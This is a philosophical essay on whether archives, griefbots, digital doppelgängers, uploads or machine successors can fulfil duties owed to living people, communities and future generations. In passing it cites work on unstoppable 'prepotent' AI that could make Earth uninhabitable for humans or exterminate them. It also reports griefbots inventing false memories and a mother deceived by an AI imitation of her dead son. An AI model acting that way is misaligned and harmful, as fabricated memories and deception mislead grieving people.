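# Whether digital continuity or simulation can satisfy obligations owed to embodied human beings

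## What is owed, to whom, and what counts as fulfilling it

Digital continuation covers the ways in which something of a person, a community or humanity as a whole might carry on in computers after the biological original has ended. The possibilities range from stored records of a life to a society of artificial beings that replaces humanity. Philosophers of mind ask whether such things could think or feel, and metaphysicians ask whether a copied mind would be the same person as the original. Digital continuation also raises a moral question, because most people accept obligations to keep one another alive, to sustain the communities they belong to, and to leave later generations able to decide how to live. These obligations arose among embodied human beings, meaning living members of *Homo sapiens* with biological bodies in a physical environment. Whether anybody could meet them by digital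 means depends on what each obligation requires and who has a claim to it.

A woman promises her father, who is in hospital, that she will visit him on Sunday. On Sunday she stays at home and sends him a well-filmed, hour-long video of her previous visit. He enjoys it, but she has still broken her promise, because she promised to visit and the video only shows a visit she had already made.

If the daughter visits her father on Sunday as promised, she fulfils her obligation, meaning that she does what it requires. A recording could also fulfil it if he only wanted to hear his granddaughter's school concert and both of them understood the visit as a way of bringing it to him. If she promised to come in person and sends the video to make up for not coming, she is offering compensation, which presupposes that the duty went unfulfilled. If a flood has closed the railway, she has an excuse and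 nobody may blame her, but her father still spends the afternoon alone. If he rings on Saturday and tells her to stay at home and rest, he gives up his claim and releases her, so there is nothing left to fulfil, excuse or make good. Only he can release her; a nurse can advise against the visit but cannot waive the promise on his behalf.

When a digital substitute is impressive, it is easy to confuse compensation, excuse or release with fulfillment of the obligation. Someone who calls a complete archive of a dying language better than nothing may well be right, but is describing compensation. Saying that nothing more could be done offers an excuse, and saying that the people owed agreed to the substitute reports a release. Each statement may be true and important, but none means that the digital form did what the obligation required.

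### Directed and undirected duties

The father can release his daughter because she owes the visit to him. In de Kenessey's (2019) example of such a directed duty, a bystander with a life preserver has an obligation to a drowning person to throw it. Likewise, someone who tramples another's sand castle for the pleasure of destruction does wrong and also wrongs its builder. May (2015), in *Directed Duties*, defines a duty as directed towards a party if violating it would wrong that party.

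What makes a duty owed to one party rather than another is disputed, and May discusses control, demand and interest theories. Roughly, under a control theory a duty is owed to whoever has power over it, for instance the power to waive it. Under a demand theory it is owed to whoever has the standing to insist on performance, and under an interest theory to whoever's interests it protects. All three theories give the same answer for the father. They give different answers for a newborn or someone who will be born in 2300, neither of whom can waive or demand anything now. Under a simple control theory, it is hard to see how anyone could owe them a duty, unless a representative may exercise the control for them, while an interest theory faces no special difficulty.

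According to *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, the person to whom a duty is owed is the proper recipient of apology and redress, and has the power to forgive. *The Significance of a Duty's Direction* adds that how much fulfilment matters to that person is morally important. If the father badly wants his daughter in the room, that counts, and a stranger's opinion that the video was just as good does not override it.

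An undirected duty is one that nobody in particular has a claim to. One example is a duty to increase the amount of happiness in the world. On many views, a duty of generosity is another, because a rich person ought to help somebody, but no particular poor person can complain of being passed over. Substitutes can satisfy undirected duties much more easily than directed ones. If the duty is to bring about a certain quantity of well-being, it doesn't matter whose well-being it is, and a population of contented digital minds might do as well as a population of contented people. Nobody can release someone from an undirected duty, since nobody holds the claim. Much of the disagreement about digital continuation depends on which sort of duty is at issue, often without either side noticing.

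### When a substitute will do

The political philosopher Robert Goodin gives an account of why some replacements settle a matter and others leave a grievance in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995). In the chapter *Theories of compensation*, he asks what a state may do to people if it makes up their losses, and concludes that some policies are impermissible even then.

Compensating someone is usually understood as giving them the full equivalent of what they lost. Goodin points out that "equivalent" has two senses. Means-replacing compensation gives people other means to the same ends, such as an artificial limb for someone who has lost a leg, or a sighted assistant who reads and writes for someone who has gone blind. Ends-displacing compensation helps people pursue different ends, so that they are as satisfied overall as they would have been without the loss. His example is an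 all-expenses-paid Mediterranean cruise for someone who has been bereaved. The cruise might in principle leave the person as well off as before, but differently off, because they still could not have what they wanted from the person who died.

An economist may reply that if people are indifferent between their old situation and the new one, they have nothing to complain about. Goodin has two answers. The first draws on Kelvin Lancaster's theory of consumer choice, in which people value goods for their characteristics. Margarine shares enough characteristics with butter to replace it, but too few with a car to replace a car, so two things can be equally valued without being able to do the same job. The second answer is moral. Most people think it is wrong for a state to shift resources from one person to another without good reason. Goodin thinks it is wrong in the same way for a state to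 shift them between the projects that make up a single person's life, even when the total stays the same.

He also appeals to practice. Societies give blind people talking books and audible signals at road crossings, but no monogamous society lets a blind man take two wives to console him. In the late 1970s, the Oxford Socio-Legal Studies Centre surveyed eighteen kinds of financial support for ill and injured people in Britain, and only four or perhaps five paid anything for pain and suffering or for lost faculties. This evidence is weaker than the moral argument, because leaving such losses unpaid is also the cheapest course and spares officials from deciding how much money to award for grief.

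In a survey of householders whom a third London airport would have displaced, 8 per cent said that no sum would compensate them for moving. Goodin takes them to mean that money cannot replace lost friends, so only ends-displacing compensation was on offer. He does not take them to mean that £5 million would leave them worse off in every sense.

Means-replacing compensation is impossible when a thing has no close substitute. Goodin's examples include bodily integrity, works of art, keepsakes and historical landmarks. People value some of these partly for how they came into being, so a facsimile that matches the original in every other respect is still a fake. If someone is owed a thing with a particular history, making a digital copy more accurate does not help fulfil the obligation. A painter can still sell a unique canvas without being wronged, because the painter agrees to the sale. Goodin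 objects to a state imposing one. The painter's consent releases the buyer from a duty that no substitute could fulfil.

Goodin's conclusion concerns what payment can legitimate in public policy. A promise between a father and a daughter is different, but the same test applies. The replacement must serve the same end of the same person. Whether it does depends on how one describes the end. If the father wanted company, a volunteer visitor might supply it, but if he wanted his daughter's company, her presence is part of the end.

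*Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage* (Page and Heyward, 2017) distinguishes means, which bring about an end, from constituents, which are part of it. In a 2005 petition, Inuit groups complained that climate change was reducing the caribou they hunted. Food from shops can replace caribou as a means to nourishment. But the petition also presented the hunt, with its skills and knowledge, as part of what made Inuit life distinctive, and if it is, no supply of food can repair its loss. Page and Heyward suggest that one can often tell means from constituents by how people describe them. People tell stories about a constituent's past and its place among other things they value, but describe a means by its useful properties. The test is sensible, but it favours people who tell stories well. For example, a man who needs his daughter at his bedside may be unable to say why.

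Page and Heyward find no straightforward way to compensate fully for some losses, such as that of an ancestral burial site, and they propose adding measures such as public apologies and memorials. *The Irreplaceability of Place* (Madock 2021) raises the same worry about homelands. Someone who loses a homeland cannot replace it the way a writer whose files are safe can replace a lost computer, with nothing to regret. Madock suggests that the concept of compensation itself may fail in such cases.

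Ordinary duties differ in how much substitution they allow. A debt of money allows about as much as any duty can. Any banknotes of the right value will do, and in most cases a friend of the debtor may hand them over, but the creditor must be the one paid. The duty to rescue a drowning swimmer is similar. A rope serves as well as a life preserver and any bystander may throw it, but it has to reach that swimmer. A parent's duty to care for a particular child is much less flexible. Parents can hire a babysitter or share the work with grandparents, but a parent who handed over all of it would usually have failed the child, however competent the staff. A parent who neglected one child and raised another, equally happy one in its place would not have fulfilled even part of the duty to the first, who would have received none of that care.

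It matters whether a proposed substitute changes the thing provided, the provider or the recipient. A change of recipient is the hardest to accept under a directed duty, and several forms of digital continuation change, or may change, the recipient.

Even a reasonable substitute may not settle an obligation completely. The daughter whom the flood kept at home has done nothing blameworthy, but it would be odd if she felt that the matter was closed. She will probably ring, apologise, and come the following week. Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for what is left when someone has failed a duty without fault or for the sake of a weightier one. Compensation does not necessarily remove it. Hayenhjelm, in *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos*, reports the dominant view that payment cannot fully repair a moral harm without apology or punishment, and explores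 how far compensation that itself expresses regret could do so. Goodin also distinguishes paying £100,000 to the widow of a soldier killed by snipers from using that figure beforehand to decide whether to buy flak jackets. The payment is right once the man is dead, but it does not make his death an acceptable alternative to protecting him.

If the people who made a digital copy of a community would still have reason to apologise to its members, that remainder is a sign that the copy did not fulfil what its makers owed them. The sign is fallible, because people also feel guilty when they have met all their obligations.

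### What the digital forms reproduce

Five forms of digital continuation recur in the discussion, and they differ in what they carry over from the original.

| Form | What it reproduces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | Information about people or communities | Experience, and any activity of its own |
| Imitation | The behaviour of a particular person, in a trained program or robot | That person's brain |
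| Uploaded mind, or emulation | The structure of a person's brain, in enough detail to run the mind on a computer | The biological body |
| Simulated community | Many people and their dealings with one another, in a running computer model | A shared physical place |
| Machine successor | A working society, or at least an intelligent being, in humanity's position | Any copy of particular people |

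The table lists these forms roughly in order of ambition, but a form does not necessarily include the one above it. A machine successor might be the most capable of them yet preserve less of any actual person than a box of letters does. A simulated community might consist of uploaded minds or of imitations, and much would depend on which. Archives and imitations already exist, but nobody has uploaded a human being, so arguments about uploading have to suppose that the technology works.

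Digital continuity or simulation would have to satisfy three obligations. The obligation to living people is to preserve their lives. This is the clearest case of a directed duty, because each person has a claim to their own survival that nobody else's survival can satisfy. The obligation to communities is to let them continue, though it is less clear who holds this claim. It might be the community itself, its present members, or those who would have grown up in it. The obligation to future people is to leave open to them the possibilities their predecessors had, including choosing differently.

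Philosophers disagree about whether this last duty is owed to anyone, partly because present choices help determine who will exist. Floris (2026) argues that those who base strong duties to the distant future on people's rights, and not only on the value of outcomes, must accept that distant future people already have rights. He adds that, other things being equal, these rights are less stringent than those of people now alive. If future people already have rights, they can be wronged, and providing for other beings instead might not satisfy their claims. If the duty is owed to no one, this objection does not apply, and machine successors are easier to defend.

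Whatever the pairing of form and obligation, the argument for digital fulfilment has the same structure:

1. The obligation requires that a certain good reach a certain party.
2. The digital form brings that good to that party.
3. It violates no other claim of theirs in doing so.
4. Therefore the digital form fulfils the obligation.

The conclusion follows only if premise 1 states everything the obligation requires. If the duty also specifies who must act, or how, then the right party may receive the good while the duty remains unfulfilled, as with the parent who delegates everything. For an undirected duty, "a certain party" becomes "some party or other", which makes premise 2 easier to satisfy.

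Premise 3 concerns the claims of the party whom the obligation protects, so it is consistent with a person sometimes fulfilling one duty while breaching another owed to someone else. A thief who repays a loan with stolen money, for example, has perhaps still repaid it. But a surgeon who extends a patient's life by an operation that the patient has refused delivers the good in question and wrongs the patient by the same act. It would be strange for the surgeon to claim to have given the patient what they were due.

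The daughter's video fails at premise 2 if the good owed was her company and passes if it was the concert. If she had filmed her father secretly, knowing that he hates cameras, it would fail at premise 3 whatever the good was. The digital forms also raise different doubts. An archive or imitation of someone who has died may benefit only readers and mourners, not the person who died. An uploaded mind may receive a real good, a life worth living, but may not be the party who had the claim. An upload made without consent also raises premise 3. For communities and future people, much of the argument is about premise 1, since people disagree about what the good is and who should receive it.

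### Narrow and broad humanity

The disagreement about who is owed these obligations extends to the meaning of "humanity". The narrow reading covers only *Homo sapiens*, while the broad reading also covers descendants of comparable moral status, including non-biological ones.

The broad reading has a long history in writing about catastrophe. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave what became a standard definition of existential risk, applying the term to an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His next sentence describes such a risk as one to humankind as a whole. The two descriptions cover the same events only as long as human beings are the only intelligent life Earth has produced. A machine that exterminated them and went on to prosper would presumably be intelligent and originate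 from Earth, so whether the first half of the definition applies would depend on whether the machine counts as life. The second half might apply anyway, if the machine created a future of little value.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of present decisions. In a footnote, they define "human" broadly to include *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, whatever their species and whether or not they are biological. This condition is more demanding than Bostrom's wording because intelligence alone does not satisfy it. They think it plausible that conscious digital beings would qualify. Someone who accepts their definition but believes that computers cannot have experiences might well conclude that, in practice, only biological descendants count.

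In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of technical research directions, Critch and Krueger (2020) focus more narrowly on the survival of the human species, because it is comparatively concrete and widely agreed to matter. The central danger they describe is "prepotent" AI, a technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop. They call it misaligned if it would create conditions in which the human species cannot survive. They list oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and tolerable levels of pressure, temperature and radiation as human needs, and contrast these with the wide range of places where machines can operate, such as the sea floor and Mars. An uploaded population would belong with the machines in this contrast. Whether an airless Earth full of running emulations is the disaster they have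 in mind therefore depends on what counts as human, and their list fits the view that it is. They also note that "human extinction" is in places shorthand for involuntary extinction, because a species could also die out willingly in a habitable world. If everyone chose to upload and let their bodies die, the result would be extinction on a narrow reading of "human", but not the kind that mainly concerns them.

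Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, observes that "human extinction" can mean many different scenarios. Some theories treat extinction as an enormous loss because of the digital people who might otherwise exist. Torres argues that if such a theory ranks a future of digital people above one of biological people, it favours extinction on the narrow definition, which counts only biological people as human.

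Suppose two delegates, Ana and Karl, sign a declaration that humanity must avoid extinction. Ana reads "humanity" narrowly, as *Homo sapiens*, while Karl reads it broadly enough to include conscious digital minds. Over the next three centuries people stop having children, the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies peacefully, and a large society of conscious digital minds carries on. Ana would say the declaration was meant to prevent this, while Karl would say humanity has survived and may be doing very well.

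Suppose a government sides with Ana and permanently bans digital minds to keep the world under human control. Greaves and MacAskill reproduce rough estimates that an Earthbound civilisation would contain about 10¹⁴ future lives without digital life and about 10¹⁸ with it. If Karl trusts those figures and measures humanity's potential by the number of good lives, the ban would eliminate 99.99% of that potential. This is a permanent and drastic curtailment in Bostrom's sense, so Karl could classify the ban as an existential disaster, even though Ana supports it as protection against one.

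## Records and imitations of individual people

A society of digital minds is still hypothetical, but records of individual people are as old as writing, and anyone with access to a language model can now create an imitation of a person as well. Once someone has died, nobody can meet the obligation to preserve that person's life, but some other obligations remain.

Suppose a woman dies who was the last person in her village able to graft an old variety of pear. Her family ought to remember her, and anyone who writes about her ought to write the truth. Her executor must carry out her will. The nephew she taught may have a duty to pass the method on.

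An archive can help with all of this, but a person must fulfil the duty by making, keeping or using it. If the nephew writes the method down and a younger gardener learns from his notes, he has met his obligation, because he owed knowledge and the notes passed it on. The will records what the woman wanted, and the executor acts on it. Remembrance is harder to fulfil through storage. A family with ten thousand photographs on a drive that nobody opens has the means to remember her but may still have forgotten her.

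A record counts as a person's testimony only if it comes from that person. If the woman had filmed a statement before she died, a court that played the film would hear her own words. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) describes how the family of Chris Pelkey, who was shot dead in a road-rage incident, used AI to make a video for an Arizona court in 2025. In it, a likeness of Pelkey delivered a victim impact statement, with forgiving words for the man who had shot him. The judge said he loved it. The family may well have been right about what Pelkey would have said, but the video was evidence of what they believed about him rather than of what he thought.

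### Whether the dead have interests

The executor might owe her work to the dead woman, to the heirs, or to nobody in particular. She can owe it to the dead woman only if it is possible to wrong the dead, and philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether events after death can be good or bad for the person who died.

Epicurus held that everything good or bad for us lies in sensation, which death ends. He added that we no longer exist once we are dead. Anyone who thinks slander can harm a dead woman therefore has to explain how it can harm someone who cannot feel it and no longer exists.

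Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher thought they could answer both. A man whose friends betray him behind his back is harmed even if he never finds out, so harm does not require experience. Pitcher says the person harmed is the woman as she was when alive. She wanted a good name, and the later slander makes it true that this want was going to be defeated. The slander does not have to act on the past to do this. Pitcher observes that if the world ended during the next president's term, that would make it true that the current president is the second to last, without doing anything to him now.

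An Epicurean can reply that this implies the woman suffered a misfortune on an afternoon when she was contented and everyone admired her, which is odd. But the Epicurean position is also awkward, because it implies that a promise made at a deathbed binds, if at all, only for the sake of the living.

On one theory of directed duties, duties protect interests, so people can still owe the woman things if her interests outlast her. On another, a duty depends on somebody's power to waive it, and she has lost that power unless she gave it to a representative while she was alive. On either theory, she can't release anyone now. A son who promised his mother to keep the farm and is going bankrupt may have an excellent excuse, but he can't ask her to release him from the promise.

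### The argument for "person extension"

Iglesias, Earp and colleagues use the term "digital doppelgänger" for a language model fine-tuned, or trained further, on one individual's data. In *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (*American Journal of Bioethics*, 2025), they ask whether such a model could offer a kind of life extension, or more precisely an extension of the person.

Iglesias and colleagues begin by asking why anyone would want a longer life. They suggest that people mostly want to prolong themselves rather than a living body. Some of the reasons concern experience, while others concern projects, influence and relationships. They then sort desires by what would satisfy them. Someone who hopes to see Halley's comet in old age has to be conscious when it returns, so being alive in a coma would not be enough. An architect who wants her cathedral built needs only that somebody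 build it. They borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which surgeons transplant the two halves of one person's brain into two new bodies. One of the resulting people could finish the quilt the original never got round to, and the other could take up the scientific career the original regretted missing.

A doppelgänger without any experiences could satisfy desires like the architect's. Feinberg and Pitcher thought that events after death can harm people. Iglesias and colleagues, following the philosopher David Boonin, argue that if so, such events can also benefit people. So a doppelgänger that completed a dead person's project, or kept spreading her values, would do her some good.

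Relationships are harder to fit in because they seem to need two people. Iglesias and colleagues compare the user of a doppelgänger with a husband who goes on loving his wife while she lies in a coma, possibly without any experience. It would be wrongheaded to tell him that the relationship had no value, and they think a similar analysis might apply to the doppelgänger. But the husband is speaking to his wife, who is alive and still has claims on him, including a claim to his visits, whereas a widower using a doppelgänger is typing to a program. He may get real comfort from it, but his wife no longer receives his attention.

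The article's bolder claim is that similarity of behaviour and aims, which it calls Relation-D, might to some degree extend the person. Its more cautious claim is that a doppelgänger could serve some of the same aims even if it extends nobody, as a second-best option for people who can't have more life. Neither claim is that the dead person's experience continues, so neither helps with a duty to keep someone alive. The cautious claim is enough for the duty to carry out a dead person's wishes. If a novelist asks her daughter to have a model complete her last book from her drafts, the daughter fulfils that duty by doing so. But if the novelist wanted to finish the book herself, nobody can fulfil that wish after her death.

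### The published objections

Several commentaries in the same issue dispute how much a doppelgänger achieves. Lazaridis (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers*, grants that one may help with certain aims but holds that doppelgängers will matter when they are conscious. Battisti (2025), in *The Authenticity Requirement*, argues that using a digital twin to secure these goods can be self-defeating. *Who Achieves What?* (2025) argues that goods the article treats as objective have a subjective side. For example, if the novelist wanted readers to admire her own writing, a chapter that a model wrote may win admiration without satisfying her wish. Häyry and Sukenick (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers Cannot Be Ethically Created*, reject creating doppelgängers at all.

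In *I Contain Multitudes*, D'Alessandro, Ford and Yankoski doubt that one doppelgänger per person would be enough. A "family heirloom" for relatives needs intimate memories and a homely manner. A "project surrogate" that carries on someone's work needs skills and commitments but not the memories. A public version should know few secrets, because strangers will try to extract them, and a research archive for historians may need little of the personality. They ask which of these fragments would be most the person. The question is awkward for the bold claim, but the cautious one still holds, because different tools can serve different wishes.

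Zohny (2025), in *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy*, worries about who would control a dead person's digital doppelgänger. Companies could charge grieving families a subscription, advertise to them in the dead person's voice, or make the doppelgänger endorse causes the person detested. Advertisers have already shown Fred Astaire dancing with a vacuum cleaner after his death. Keeping a doppelgänger offline wouldn't fully prevent misuse, because anyone who can talk to it at length can record its answers and train a copy. The article Zohny is responding to imagines a person facing a nuclear strike who can either die outright or leave a doppelgänger behind, with safeguards for private data. Zohny replies that initial safeguards guarantee nothing over centuries, so leaving a doppelgänger creates an indefinite risk of misuse.

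This objection, like the argument it opposes, assumes that events after death can affect the dead. Without that assumption, exploitation can't harm the dead, though it can harm their families. With it, a doppelgänger can harm its original as well as benefit her, and she can do nothing about either. Zohny's suggestion that the harm might be unbounded is less convincing, since most people probably have only a slight interest in what strangers will think of them in three hundred years.

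Five of the original authors later worked with D'Alessandro and others on a paper about an international consensus, *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues). It describes such systems as reproducing "aspects or signs" of a person's psychology, which is closer to the cautious claim than to the bold one.

### How mourners use them

People already talk to imitations of their dead, which researchers call griefbots, deadbots or generative ghosts. *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) reports interviews with 26 people in China who had used one for at least a month, two of them for two years. Seventeen used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot. A user typically describes the dead person, supplies that person's favourite phrases or the story of a relationship, and sometimes adds a cloned voice.

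After that, the user keeps adjusting the chatbot. One woman left out anything that might shame her grandmother. Another corrected the program with "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way", and admitted that she was gradually forgetting her father's sternness because she didn't want him to become like that. The first woman showed the AI grandmother an old photograph and got back a detailed story about a scarf on a windy day. She could not tell whether she had forgotten the episode or the program had invented it. Many users found comfort. One felt guilty for having once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and she felt that the chatbot was forgiving her, though she said she knew it wasn't real.

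*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled study of 16 bereaved people aged 22 to 50. Each participant chatted by text with GPT-4 for about twenty minutes while it wrote as the dead person, and for another twenty while it described that person in the third person. A researcher relayed the messages and lightly edited the replies. Participants mostly found the first-person version more immediate, but several also addressed the third-person narrator as "grandma" or "grandpa". They cared more about tone than about facts. For one man, the illusion ended when the chatbot used a greeting his stepfather would never have used, even though the details of his stepfather's background were correct.

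GPT-4 had only the participants' own descriptions to work from, and no letters, messages or recordings by the dead. A strong sense of presence is therefore poor evidence that a program has captured anyone accurately. When one participant was a child, her grandmother had told her she would visit her after death, and the participant thanked the chatbot for keeping the promise. The moment clearly mattered to her, but her grandmother had done nothing to keep the promise, and the participant had supplied the chatbot's material herself.

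Neither study can show how these chatbots affect grief over time. Both were small and lacked a comparison group, and Li and Lan think that recruiting online may have attracted people already open to the technology. *Mental Health Professionals’ Views on Artificial Intelligence as an Aide for Children* (2025) describes the psychological impact of griefbots as untested. In *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’*, Lindemann (2022) fears a "pseudo-bond" in which a mourner comes to trust that the program is the dead person. One participant in Manning and colleagues' study said her brother was still asking months later how the dead woman could have done this to him, and thought he might get addicted to looking for an answer.

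Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges*, raise a problem that larger trials would not solve. Grieving is partly how people work out what they have lost. If most mourners used griefbots, they might understand loss differently and judge the bots by standards the bots had helped to form.

### Consent from both sides

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, recommend that providers obtain consent from both the person whose data they use and the person who will talk to the chatbot, restrict the services to adults, and plan how to retire a chatbot sensitively. However, Sebastian Porsdam Mann, who co-wrote the doppelgänger article, told ScienceNews.dk in *Digital doppelgängers may extend lifespan* that nothing in current law stops people from making a personalised model of someone who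 has not agreed.

The mourner's consent matters separately from the dead person's. The Philippine news site Inquirer discusses an elderly mother in China who was deceived into a relationship with an AI version of her dead son. Neither of them had agreed to it. Even if the son had, others would still have owed his mother the truth.

Consent given before death also has to cover later changes to the program, because users may correct it, companies may update it, and the dead can't withdraw their consent. A father who agreed to a faithful likeness has not agreed to a milder version that his daughter would prefer to remember.

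### A mother's chatbot

In an interview with Science News, *Should we use AI to resurrect digital 'ghosts' of the dead?*, Nowaczyk-Basińska describes an imaginary case in which a terminally ill woman leaves a griefbot to help her eight-year-old son grieve. Nowaczyk-Basińska thinks exposing children to the technology might be very risky. Suppose everything goes as well as it could. The mother spends months recording material, the chatbot is faithful and secure, the boy understands that it is a program, and the aunt who will raise him approves.

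| What the mother owes her son | Does the chatbot meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The truth about her, the family and its illnesses | Yes, where it repeats what she recorded | He needs information, and he gets it |
| Skills and advice she wanted him to have | Yes, if he learns from them | She chose them for him while she was alive |
| Comfort when he is upset | Partly | Her phrases and voice may soothe him, but nobody holds him |
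| Guidance when he is fifteen | Partly | The reply predicts what she would have said, and she never knew him at fifteen |
| Food, a home and protection | No | He needs adults who can act for him |
| Her own love and attention | No | The program imitates her affection, and she is not there to feel it |

Where the answer is yes, the mother fulfilled the duty herself by preparing something that would reach her son. She could have done much of it with a camera. Iglesias and colleagues mention mothers with HIV who filmed advice for their children and valued the videos partly because they controlled the story the children would inherit. A film can't answer new questions, but it contains only what the mother said. A chatbot that invents a windy afternoon and a scarf could mislead a boy who has few memories to check it against, which would work against the first duty in the table.

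She has not wronged him by dying, and nobody could blame her for the duties she can no longer perform. She can still arrange for his food and shelter by naming a guardian and leaving money, neither of which needs a chatbot. Her love and attention are a different matter, because she can't appoint anyone to supply them as hers. (An uploaded mind would raise the further question of whether it was his mother.)

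The user studies offer little reassurance about a child. The youngest person in either was seventeen, and Li and Lan found chatbots closest to healthy grieving when users kept some distance. An eight-year-old may not be able to keep that distance, and he can't give the consent that Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska ask of users. His aunt would have to judge when he should talk to it and when to put it away. If she left him alone with it every evening because it kept him quiet, she would be failing in her own duty to him.

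## Whether a simulated human being would have a human life

A chatbot that imitates a dead mother reproduces the sort of thing she used to say, and nobody need suppose that it feels anything. A simulated human being would be far more ambitious: a running computer model of a whole person, with a modelled brain, a modelled body and surroundings to live in. Suppose a computer runs a model of a small town where a woman called Marta keeps a bakery. She gets up at four, grumbles about the cold and is proud of her rye bread. If nobody is there to feel the cold, an obligation to give people good lives cannot be an obligation to her. If she does feel it, her life might still lack some of what embodied people owe one another. (Whether she would be the same person as anyone who had lived before is a separate question.)

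### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Functionalists hold that experience depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of, while biological theorists hold that only living things can have experiences. The best-known argument for functionalism is in David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.) Chalmers describes a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. He argues that two systems with the same organisation, in enough detail to determine all their behaviour, have exactly the same kinds of experience.

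He argues for this by supposing that it is false and working out what would follow. A man with a throbbing headache is watching a basketball game, where he sees bright red and yellow uniforms and hears the crowd roar. Surgeons replace one of his neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every signal just as the neuron did. They replace the rest one by one until no neurons remain. Because each chip works as its neuron did, the man says and does exactly what he would have without the surgery. If the all-silicon man at the end experiences nothing, his experience must have been lost at some point during the replacement.

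Suppose a man's conscious experience disappeared as surgeons replaced his neurons with silicon. If it disappeared all at once, a single neuron, or a few molecules within one, would make the difference between a vivid scene and nothing, and the surgeons could switch the scene on and off by swapping one cell. Chalmers knows of no other law of nature that jumps like this. If the experience faded gradually, the man halfway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would exclaim at bright red uniforms while seeing a tepid pink, and complain of noise while hearing a distant rumble. Joe would be rational, attentive and in good working order, yet wrong about almost everything he was feeling. Chalmers finds it much easier to believe that the experience never faded, in which case the all-silicon man has it too.

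A companion argument concerns what the experience is like. In Chalmers's thought experiment, surgeons install a silicon copy of one of a man's brain circuits beside the original, with a switch between them. If silicon produced an experience of blue where neurons produced red, flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look blue to him and then red again, yet he would notice nothing, because his thinking would run exactly as before. Chalmers argues that denying his principle has less plausible consequences than people expect, though he does not claim to have proved it.

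The philosopher John Searle accepted that replacing a person's neurons with chips could take away his experience without changing his behavior. He imagined a patient whose sight shrinks as the chips go in. The patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient could hold the new thought that he is going blind. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did before his sight began to shrink, and Searle would hardly attribute the patient's horror to the chips.

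Marta has no chips wired into a skull, so the argument needs a further step to cover her. Chalmers replaces the neurons with tiny people who follow the neurons' rules. These people then take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until a single clerk does all the work with marks on paper, roughly as a processor updates a stored model. Someone can accept that the silicon brain is conscious without accepting that the clerk's system is. Supporters of integrated information theory, for example, think consciousness requires a physical causal structure that ordinary computers lack, whatever program they run.

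The replacement argument also assumes that an exact functional copy of the brain is possible. Chalmers (2014) accepts in *Mind Uploading* that no program could be such a copy if neurons do something that can't be computed. The argument covers only models that reproduce the brain's workings in fine detail. If Marta were a game character whose lines came from a language model, her complaints about the cold would sound the same, but the argument would give no reason to think she felt it.

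Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, argues that biological theorists can resist the argument without claiming that Joe is deluded. Suppose admirers of Aristotle replace the bronze in a statue of him with gold, a speck at a time. At some point it is indeterminate whether the statue is still a bronze, but it is never a bronze of somebody else. If an experience is a pattern of brain activity, the same may happen to Joe. The pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that the thing with the pattern is a brain. Halfway through, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he definitely has no other experience in its place, so he is never definitely seeing pink while reporting red.

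This works only if experience comes as a whole. Suppose the surgeons replace all the neurons for vision first. Joe would presumably go blind but keep his hearing, and his failure to notice would be as strange as before. Mogensen replies that activity in the hearing areas is conscious only as part of a pattern across the brain, so sight cannot disappear alone. That claim is disputed, as is the possibility of borderline cases of consciousness, an idea that Chalmers and others find hard to accept. Mogensen shows that a biological theory can survive the replacement argument, but he gives no independent reason to believe one.

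### Simulated storms and living bodies

Searle argued in 1980 that simulating a mind does not produce one, just as a simulated rainstorm does not leave anyone drenched. He imagined a man turning valves in a system of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system produces correct Chinese answers, but the man doesn't understand them, and Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together did. In his view, the brain's physical powers produce understanding, and the pipes copy only the form of what the brain does.

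Chalmers agrees that a simulated storm is not wet, because wetness does not depend only on organisation. But some properties do, such as being a computer, so a simulated computer really is a computer. Searle's comparison with rain therefore works only if experience is like wetness in this respect, which is what he needed to show. As for the pipes, Chalmers points out that it seems just as odd for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, and they do. This reply removes the appeal to intuition, but he still needs the replacement argument to conclude that Marta feels anything.

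Other critics are more specific about which physical powers matter. Enactivists, drawing on the biologist Francisco Varela, see the mind as an activity of a living body maintaining itself and dealing with its surroundings. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, take up the biological idea behind this view, autopoiesis, or self-production, and hold that only a self-producing system can be a subject of experience. A living cell takes in raw matter and builds from it the components that do the building, including the membrane that separates the cell from everything else. A data centre gets its parts from factories, and people decide where a program running on it begins and ends. Bekkers and Ciaunica support their criterion with a metaphysics in which experience is fundamental and a living body is what a subject looks like from outside, but a reader could take the criterion seriously without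 accepting the metaphysics. The criterion doesn't require carbon, so an artificial organism that built and repaired itself might meet it.

A functionalist could offer to simulate the metabolism as well, so that Marta's modelled cells build modelled components. Bekkers and Ciaunica would answer that a simulated kidney filters no blood. They can add that nothing in the machine is at stake for Marta, since the hardware would be unharmed if her modelled cells starved and could go on simulating the bakery without her. The functionalist will ask why that should affect whether she feels hungry, given that everything in her modelled brain happens as it would in a hungry woman's.

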